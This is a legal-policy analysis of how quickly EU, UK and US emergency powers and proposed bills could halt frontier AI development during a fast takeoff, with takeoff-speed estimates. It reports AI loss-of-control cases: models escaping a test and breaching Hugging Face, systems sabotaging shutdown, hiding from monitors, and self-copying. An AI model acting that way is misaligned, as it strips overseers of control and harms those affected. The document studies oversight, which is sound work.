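The quickest instrument is an implementing act that applies immediately. The Commission adopts it alone, then consults a committee of member-state officials within 14 days. If the committee votes against the act, the Commission normally has to repeal it. In any case, the act lapses after at most six months unless the underlying law sets a different period. On 29 January 2021, during a dispute over late deliveries of COVID-19 vaccines, the Commission used this procedure to require export permits for vaccines made in the EU, and the requirement took effect the next day.

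The Commission can do this only where an existing law allows urgent acts. EU trade law does, but the AI Act provides only for the ordinary committee procedure, in which member states vote first. The Commission can update some parts of the AI Act, including the computing threshold for systemic risk, through a different measure called a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. They can extend this to six months, or shorten it if both tell the Commission that they won't object. A sentence in the Omnibus could have added an urgent procedure for frontier models, at no cost to companies until the Commission used it.

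### State laws in the United States

American states have regulated frontier developers with much shorter delays, mainly because their laws require companies to publish and report information. Companies can do this without waiting for technical standards to be written.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the state's default date for new laws. New York's RAISE Act took far longer. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes for six months before signing it.

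| Law | Final vote | Signature | Application date | Days from vote | Days from signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 13 Sept 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 110 | 94 |
| New York RAISE Act | 12 June 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 568 | 378 |

California's law took effect three days after the three-month window closed, even counting from its signing. It took 359 days from its introduction in January 2025, just within the one-year window. New York's law fits none of the windows, whether counted from introduction or from signing.

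Illinois followed with SB 315, which the legislature passed in spring 2026 and the governor later signed. Illinois bills passed by the end of May take effect by default on the following 1 January, so SB 315's default date would match New York's. Federal drafts also tend to include a delay, such as the 18 months in the draft SAFE AI Act.

The three state laws share a basic design, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with a federal proposal. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including how they decide about using their models internally. The state laws therefore cover a company that keeps its best model for its own research, while the EU Act may not. Illinois also requires audits by an outside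 firm.

Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California allows 15 days, which is longer than a two-week takeoff, but shortens this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports could give officials an early warning, but the laws don't give them the power to order a halt to training. The penalties are fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

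Congress could also remove these duties before a takeoff starts. In mid-2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The draft would create similar federal duties, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to hire the auditors who check compliance. If the block on state laws took effect on enactment, Illinois could lose its audits up to a year before the federal ones started.

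## Emergency powers enacted in advance

None of the state frontier laws lets an official order a halt, but a legislature can create that power in advance. This is called a standby power, an emergency power written into a statute that can be used only when a stated condition is met. Legislators debate the condition beforehand, so in an emergency the official only has to decide whether the facts meet it.

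The statute can make such an order binding as soon as it is delivered. Officials then need time only to write the order and, if the statute requires, to gather evidence or hear the company first.

### Britain's general-purpose version

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens national security. The Act lists what counts as damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food or energy. An AI-driven attack on banks or power stations would fit that list.

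Ministers can act once an emergency is about to occur, provided that the regulations are necessary, proportionate and urgent. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including banning an activity or seizing property, but they can't ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

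Suppose a minister signs a ban on a British training run on 1 March and puts it before Parliament the next day. The developer has to stop that day, 1 March. The ban lapses after 8 March unless both Houses approve it. Even if they do, it lapses after 30 March, although ministers can make a new one if the conditions still hold. If Parliament is on a long break, it has to return within five days. Courts can also quash the ban.

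Ministers didn't use these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, said this was because the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify clearly as an emergency under the Act. A takeoff that officials had watched for months might raise the same doubt, so an emergency power meant for AI would work better if it named the danger it covers.

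### What would trigger an order

Two bills introduced in the US House in July 2026 would create powers specifically for AI. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary stop work on a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary shut down AI systems.

| Part of the power | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
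|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of a catastrophe | An incident that has already occurred outside testing |
| Evidence | Preliminary judgment at first, written finding later | Determination that the incident occurred |
| Scope | Development, release and internal use | Mainly running the system and user access |
| Warning to the company | Required unless the risk is too imminent | None required |
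| Court review | Normally only after a final order | Available at once |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | None |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The secretary can act when such a risk is "present or impending", so a forecast may be enough.

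The Kill Switch Act has lower damage thresholds, at 10 deaths or $100 million, but the damage must already have happened. Other incidents count even if they do no damage, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Neither trigger quite describes a takeoff. If AI systems made research ten times as fast while remaining under their developer's control and hurting nobody, neither bill would let officials act on the acceleration alone. The commerce secretary would have to show that the work was about to produce something like a usable weapon or a model that could escape. The homeland security secretary would have to wait until a system did something on the list.

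### Who decides, and on what evidence

Every halt under the FRONTIER Act starts with a provisional order. The secretary can issue one based only on a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent, before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include an assessment that applies them.

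The secretary has to consult a new under secretary for AI security before issuing either order, but doesn't need that official's agreement. Someone would have to fill the post before the secretary could use the power, but a determined secretary could probably arrange that quickly.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary acts through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill requires a report to Congress after an order, but no written explanation to the company.

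Under both bills, officials could use the emergency power without waiting for new regulations. But under the Kill Switch Act, companies wouldn't have to maintain a shutdown mechanism until the department wrote a rule requiring one, which it would have to do within 90 days. If officials ordered a shutdown in the first few weeks, a company might have no tested way to carry it out.

### What an order could stop

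The FRONTIER Act has a much wider scope. An order can restrict development, release or internal use, so it could stop a company from training a model or using its best model for AI research. The secretary can also limit the order to certain users or purposes, or allow work to continue under specified safeguards.

An order would normally also cover modified versions of the named model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Otherwise, a company could halt one model and continue recursive self-improvement with its successor. The order may still not cover some successors. If the halted model had designed better training software but the successor learned from other data, the company could argue that the successor wasn't trained on the old model's outputs. The secretary would then have to amend the order to name the successor.

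The measures listed in the Kill Switch Act are stopping a system from running, cutting off users' access and shutting the system down completely. The list isn't exhaustive, so officials might also try to stop training, but the company could reasonably argue that the bill covers only systems already in operation.

The Kill Switch Act may also be slow to cover new models. It applies only to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court applied that test to each model separately, a model released in March wouldn't be covered until the following January at the earliest, however dangerous it was. Officials could argue that a company's revenue from older models is enough, and the department could change the definition by rule.

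### Notice, courts and expiry

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before it receives a provisional order. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing and give the company a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order takes effect on delivery but must set a timetable for compliance.

The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If the company asks on day 10 and the secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40. That leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the company asks sooner, the provisional order lapses sooner, seven days after the decision.

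A final order lasts 90 days, so the two orders together could last up to 135 days, enough to cover the three-month window. A year-long halt would need at least three renewals, each with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A company usually can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, and then only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, but the final order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

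The Kill Switch Act has nearly the opposite arrangement. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the request counts as refused if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. But an order has no end date, so the company has to persuade the department or a court to lift it.

The penalties differ too. A fine of $20 million a day would use up a year's revenue in 25 days for a company that earned $500 million a year from its system. A much richer company might decide that a decisive lead was worth the fine. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, but executives who willfully disobey an order could go to prison, and that threat is probably the stronger deterrent in a race.

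### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act had a text before the breach became public. Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' involvement. Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as a response to the breach, claiming in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the problems behind both that incident and the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic.

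That may explain why the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is where this one began. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. Government lawyers could counter that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the models were still trying to complete the test they had been given.

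The FRONTIER Act would have applied to the models, because it covers development and internal use and has no general exception for testing. Its list of dangerous conduct also includes a cyberattack without human oversight. The secretary would have had difficulty showing that the danger was large enough. No one has reported damage from the breach close to $1 billion, so an order would have depended on a prediction that the same models could soon do something far worse.

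Even a well-drafted power would have come too late to prevent this attack, because the government can't halt a model it doesn't know has escaped. An order on 21 July could only have stopped OpenAI from running the models again. The FRONTIER Act does require developers to report a loss of control, including one during a test.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let officials issue halting orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other duties would begin 18 months later. It would have covered the breach only if those orders can apply to models that are still being tested. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls for truly independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. A monitor at OpenAI might have noticed the escape sooner, but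 would have needed someone with the power to act on the warning.

### Where the bills stand

None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. The FRONTIER Act was also still in the House while Trahan revised its treatment of state laws. The SAFE AI Act remained a draft.

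Lieu will have more influence in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. Broadband Breakfast reported that he is also drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate bill that would also let the federal government block unsafe models. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were still debating what role federal courts should play. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*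 (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. The June order against Anthropic partly supports this claim, but it was based on export law and didn't cover the company's own research. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Rand Paul blocked in the Senate, wouldn't fill this gap because it leaves the decision to the companies.

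The FRONTIER Act would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent officials from avoiding the bill's safeguards by sending an export-control letter instead. But they could still use other laws if they gave a different reason, such as ordinary concerns about foreign espionage.

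### Preparing to use the power

An official with the power to order a halt still needs to know when to use it. Wasil and colleagues' 2024 paper *AI Emergency Preparedness* considers how the US government would handle three situations: a system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users get around a released model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. It treats the ability to detect such threats as part of preparedness, along with response plans written beforehand. RAND's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also covers detection, escalation and containment.

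The FRONTIER Act has one mechanism of this kind. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with continuous access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That is fast enough for a two-week takeoff, unlike the 15 days the Kill Switch Act gives companies to report an incident.

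But the verifiers wouldn't exist when the bill passed. Commerce would first have to write licensing rules through notice and comment, with a 180-day deadline, and then license the verifiers. So the emergency power would be available at least several months before the verifiers, its best source of evidence. The draft SAFE AI Act could leave an even longer gap, since most of its other duties start so late.

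Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing body) to monitor recursive self-improvement by tracking how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures on AI-driven development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Congress could use these figures to write a takeoff trigger into law, such as a specified increase in the speed of AI research with little human involvement. Researchers would first have to agree on a reliable measure, and companies would have an incentive to report low numbers.

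Some preparation needs no new statute. Officials could draft template orders, keep a list of contacts at each developer, and rehearse a shutdown with the companies and their cloud providers. A rehearsal might reveal, for instance, that a company could cut off customers' access in minutes but would need two days to find every internal copy of a model.

### Objections, and what the safeguards cost in time

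Officials could use a halting power to punish a critic. One of the two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic found this kind of retaliation. The FRONTIER Act includes two safeguards that don't delay an order. The secretary must send each order to Congress within three days and justify it with evidence at the hearing.

If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company might never get a court to review it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but a complaint that one order punished a company's speech might not qualify. The secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so the harm would normally stop at 45 days. In a fast takeoff, though, 45 days could decide which company wins.

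A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would require a judge's approval to suspend a model. Only Commerce could request a suspension, and it would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The casualty and damage thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic would be writing rules for itself, but requiring a judge's approval is an ordinary protection against abuse.

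The delay would be anything from a few hours to several weeks, depending on how much evidence the judge wanted. Congress could avoid most of it by borrowing from US surveillance law, which lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once but requires an application to a special court within seven days. An AI order would likewise bind the company immediately and lapse after a week unless a judge approved it. This seems better than either bill's arrangement.

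Officials will sometimes stop a model that isn't dangerous, as Anthropic argued they did in June. If a company earns $10 billion a year from a model, a 45-day halt would cost it about $1.2 billion in revenue, which is more than the minimum property damage that would count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act.

A technical assessment before an order would help prevent mistakes, but good tests could take weeks. The FRONTIER Act requires an assessment only for a final order, so the requirement doesn't delay the initial response. The Act also requires the secretary to lift an order once the risk has passed, and to respond within 14 days when a company asks for an order to be lifted. A shorter first order, of perhaps two weeks, would limit the harm from a mistaken order but give officials less time to test the model before deciding whether to continue the order.

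The triggers for emergency powers can be vague. The Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes pursuing a goal that nobody intended, which could describe a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files. The department would have to respond proportionately, but a company couldn't easily predict what would justify a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage figures look more precise, but they apply to a future event whose likelihood experts may dispute.

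Published test methods would help with both problems. If Commerce announced that a model able to copy itself out of a secure test environment counted as an imminent risk, developers could test their own models for that ability. Writing the methods would take months, but officials could do it before an emergency. They would also need a way to act on dangers the methods missed, because a trigger precise enough to satisfy every company would probably exclude the first new kind of threat.

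**Disruption to users.** A hospital or bank that relied on a model could lose it without warning, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same concern about business continuity. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version. Moving a hospital to a backup might take hours if it had prepared one and weeks if it hadn't.

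This objection is much weaker against an order to stop training or internal research, since neither serves outside customers. Those are also the activities that matter most in a takeoff, and the Kill Switch Act barely covers them.

Emergency powers can last indefinitely if they are renewed. Presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. The FRONTIER Act also sets no limit on the number of 90-day renewals, although each needs a new finding that a court can review.

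The British approach is stricter, because emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses vote to keep them. This doesn't delay the first order, but a necessary order could lapse if legislators failed to act. In September 2026 the House of Representatives was due to leave Washington until after the midterm elections, as WLRN noted in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under a rule like Britain's, an order issued that month could have lapsed before members returned. Congress could avoid this by requiring its leaders to recall members within a few days of an order, as the British law does, and by guaranteeing a vote that no single senator could block.

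## Which legal changes fit inside a fast takeoff

An emergency power helps only if officials can use it before the takeoff ends. Researchers have tried to estimate how much time officials would have, but they have little data and their models leave out a lot.

### How long a takeoff might last

Most recent estimates concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms and data used to build their successors while the number of chips stays roughly the same. This feedback can be fast because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

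In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, simulated how fast AI would progress once it could do all AI research. The results depend on how much research speeds up at that point, how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimated a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They based the limit partly on interviews about how far software could exceed the efficiency of the human brain. In a reply to a commenter, one of them accepted that their range for the limit was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

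Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, did a simpler calculation. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write the speed of software progress as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra progress extra researchers bring, and β how fast new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

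Historical data on AI research give average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as doublings in training efficiency do now, progress reaches ten times today's pace after nine doublings, or about 17 months. At that pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

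Seventeen months is too long to count as a fast takeoff, but most of the speedup would come near the end. On the same figures, software quality would double between three and four times in the first year after full automation, compared with about 2.7 times at today's pace, and officials could easily mistake that for an ordinary good year. The last four of the nine doublings would take little more than three months, compared with a year and a half at today's pace.

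The 17-month estimate also depends on research not suddenly speeding up when AI takes it over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one day. Once models reach expert level, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If that workforce tripled the speed of research from the first day, the nine doublings would take less than six months.

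The least reliable number in the calculation is *r*. The central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the 90% interval extends below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. The data also come from years in which companies bought far more chips, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

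Training time is another obstacle to a fast takeoff. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so a three-month takeoff might have room for only one new generation of models, unless developers kept improving the same model after its main training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the length of each cycle of the feedback loop as pivotal and concludes that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Experiments could also become a bottleneck if they need more computing power as frontier models grow. In that case, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

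*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. This loop would strengthen an acceleration that lasts years but probably wouldn't shorten one that lasts weeks.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI systems go from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about nine months. The group has since replaced the forecasting model behind that scenario with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates each stage from fully automated coding to AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The new model puts automated coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, uses eight parameters in its own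 version, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of those 33 could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Reasons to expect no fast takeoff

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. By their rough calculation, that would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, to make AI research 15% more productive.

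To see how close companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, and the engineers probably overestimated it. The threshold is 15% per point, which would have made them about nine times as productive. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also point to political barriers, such as the local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

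Forecasters have mostly been cautious about predicting a fast takeoff. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts could be compatible, since a system might build its successor without tripling the pace of AI progress.

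Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers see newer systems, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who compare AI research tools to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people faster without causing explosive growth.

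Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning was about danger more than speed, and people could also lose control of AI in a slow takeoff.

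Companies have already automated a good deal of AI research. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, and that the share of its research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely do research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarizes a paper by Chan and colleagues. These are the companies' own measurements. People are still necessary for now, because OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. If recent trends continue, AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Chan and colleagues.

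### The instruments side by side

The table compares the fastest realistic version of each legal instrument with the three takeoff windows. The first column of days applies when officials already have the authority they need, and the second applies when legislators must grant it first.

For US instruments, the second column adds between 16 and 64 days. The CARES Act took 16 days from the declaration of the pandemic to the president's signature, and the 2026 permitting law took at least 64. The EU and UK figures use the fastest and slowest of the laws covered earlier that legislators passed under time pressure.

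| Instrument | Days with existing authority | Fits within | Days if legislators must act first | Fits within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order to one company to stop something | 0–3 | Two weeks | 16–67 | Three months |
| US order with newly designed duties | 21–80 | Three months | 37–144 | Three months if Congress hurries |
| President's ban on foreign transactions | 0–1 | Two weeks | 16–65 | Three months |
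| President's order for company reports | 90 | Three months, by a day | 106–154 | One year |
| US interim final rule, hurried | 47 | Three months | 63–111 | Three months if Congress hurries |
| US notice-and-comment rule, hurried | 168 | One year | 184–232 | One year |
| US notice-and-comment rule, typical | 461 | None | 477–525 | None |
| EU order to restrict a released model | 0–14 | Two weeks | 19–264 | Three months at best |
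| UK emergency regulations | 0 | Two weeks | 1–14 | Two weeks |
| Chinese ministry rule, after the draft | 126–200 | One year | No example | Unknown |

Statutes that give companies time to prepare, such as California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, do worse than most of these.

Existing legal authority matters more than procedure for the fastest instruments. Without it, the US government can't issue a stop order within two weeks, even if Congress moves as fast as it does in a crisis.

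The more favourable column doesn't apply to the activity that matters most in a takeoff, which is a company using AI for its own research. No US statute clearly lets officials stop an American company from doing this at home, so the United States is in the second column for this activity until Congress enacts a standby power. The EU has the same problem with models that a company never puts on the market.

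### A three-month takeoff, day by day

Suppose AI systems take over most of the research at one American company on day 0, and the takeoff ends on day 91. Officials have to find out about the takeoff before they can decide to act, but the comparison so far assumed that they decide on the first day.

Detection here means that someone in government receives information suggesting that research has sped up sharply. Officials then spend 7 days verifying this by sending experts to check the company's figures, for instance to make sure the models haven't merely become better at a particular test. The decision takes another 5 days, since several departments and the White House will want a say. Drafting and procedure come next, followed by the time the company needs to comply.

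Days left = 91 − detection − 7 − 5 − drafting and procedure − compliance

A stop order takes 3 days to draft and 1 day to carry out. New duties, such as constant monitoring of automated research, take 21 days to design and 14 to put into practice. An interim final rule takes 47 days, and companies need 7 more to comply. If Congress has to pass a statute first, add 16 days at its crisis pace or 64 at the pace of the permitting law. The table shows how many days of the takeoff remain once the company has complied.

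| Instrument | Detected on day 0 | Day 14 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Drops out if detected on or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order, existing authority | 75 | 61 | 45 | 15 | Day 75 |
| Crisis statute, then stop order | 59 | 45 | 29 | Too late | Day 59 |
| Order with new duties | 44 | 30 | 14 | Too late | Day 44 |
| Interim final rule | 25 | 11 | Too late | Too late | Day 25 |
| Quick ordinary statute, then stop order | 11 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Day 11 |
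| Crisis statute, then interim final rule | 9 | Too late | Too late | Too late | Day 9 |
| Notice-and-comment rule, hurried | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | Never in time |

If officials detect the takeoff halfway through, on day 45, stop orders are the only legal change that still fits. A stop order under existing authority would take effect with 30 days of the takeoff remaining, and one that needs a crisis statute would take effect with 14.

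The assumed numbers could all be wrong, but the result doesn't depend much on any one of them. If verification took two weeks instead of one, officials would have to detect the takeoff a week earlier for each instrument to work in time, and within the first few days for the two slowest statutory routes. The detection date matters most, because if officials learned of the takeoff on day 14 instead of day 45, they would gain 31 days, almost twice as long as a stop order takes for all the steps after detection.

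Past detection delays are not reassuring. The SolarWinds attack went unnoticed for about nine months, three times as long as this whole takeoff. OpenAI identified its models' part in the Hugging Face breach five days after the disclosure, but that breach had an outside victim who could raise the alarm, and faster research inside a company does not.

If these three months resembled the last stretch in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality would double four times, including twice in the final 36 days. A stop order that took effect on day 55 would therefore still prevent about half of the doublings, although the models would already be much more dangerous than on day 0.

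On these assumptions, none of the instruments would work in a two-week takeoff, because even a stop order takes 16 days after detection. Officials would have to verify and decide within a few days, or rely on duties that already apply. In a one-year takeoff, even a hurried notice-and-comment rule would take effect in time if officials noticed the takeoff before day 178 and already had the authority to write the rule.

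### "Law is too slow to matter"

This argument assumes that a takeoff would end before a new legal duty could begin. That is wrong for orders under existing authority, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. For ordinary rules and statutes, the assumption clearly holds if the takeoff lasts three months, but nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. If full automation takes 17 months to raise the pace tenfold, officials have time for a rulemaking, although they may not realise early on that they need one.

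The argument also leaves out duties that already apply when the takeoff starts. Chan and colleagues agree that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking and conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

No US statute clearly allows a stop order against internal research. As long as that remains true, the law may well be too slow for a fast takeoff, but the delay would result from a choice that legislators can still change.

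### "Warning signs will start the legal process first"

Optimists reply that AI won't go from ordinary tool to runaway researcher overnight, so legislators will see signs of a takeoff and start work before it begins. On this view, the time available to change the law should include the months before the takeoff.

The rise from 1% to 26% in five months at Anthropic is one early sign, and the rising gain in productivity per point of capability may be another. But outsiders can't see all the signs, because companies choose which of these figures to publish. Chan and colleagues found that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. The early signs will also be weaker if AI speeds up research relatively little before coding is fully automated, as in the AI Futures Project's newer model.

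Officials also have to agree on what the signs mean. Some experts see the start of a feedback loop in the same figures that others attribute to better office software. Cunningham and colleagues list data that would help settle this, including how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how companies divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, officials could at least see whether the gain per point was approaching 15%.

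Someone has to act on warning signs, and months of public warnings in 2026 weren't enough to get Congress to pass a law on frontier safety. Warning signs would help much more if a statute already specified what should happen when a given indicator passed a given level.

### "AI will speed up government too"

If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, it might do the same for officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists tools for coordination and competent governance among the possible benefits of rapid AI progress, and Chan and colleagues want governments to work out how to use AI safely to make policy.

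AI would save officials the most time on legal changes that take long to draft. If, in the three-month example, AI cut verification from 7 days to 2 and the drafting of an interim final rule from 30 days to 3, the rule would take 34 days after detection instead of 66. Officials could then detect the takeoff as late as day 56 and still use the rule. A stop order would take 9 days instead of 16, a smaller saving because it has so little text to draft.

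A legislature can't delegate its vote to AI, though. During a takeoff, the best models may also exist only inside the developer, leaving officials with an earlier generation. If the company lent them its newest model, they would be asking that model whether to shut it down. Chan and colleagues consider using AI to oversee AI an unsolved problem, so officials couldn't safely rely on the answer.

The company's lawyers would also have AI, so they could produce objections and court filings as fast as the government produced orders. A judge would still have to read both.

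### "Law can't bind a system that has escaped"

A court can fine or imprison a developer, but those penalties would not deter an AI system that has copied itself to other computers, because it has no bank account and no reason to fear prison. On this view, legal orders are useful only if they take effect before the system escapes.

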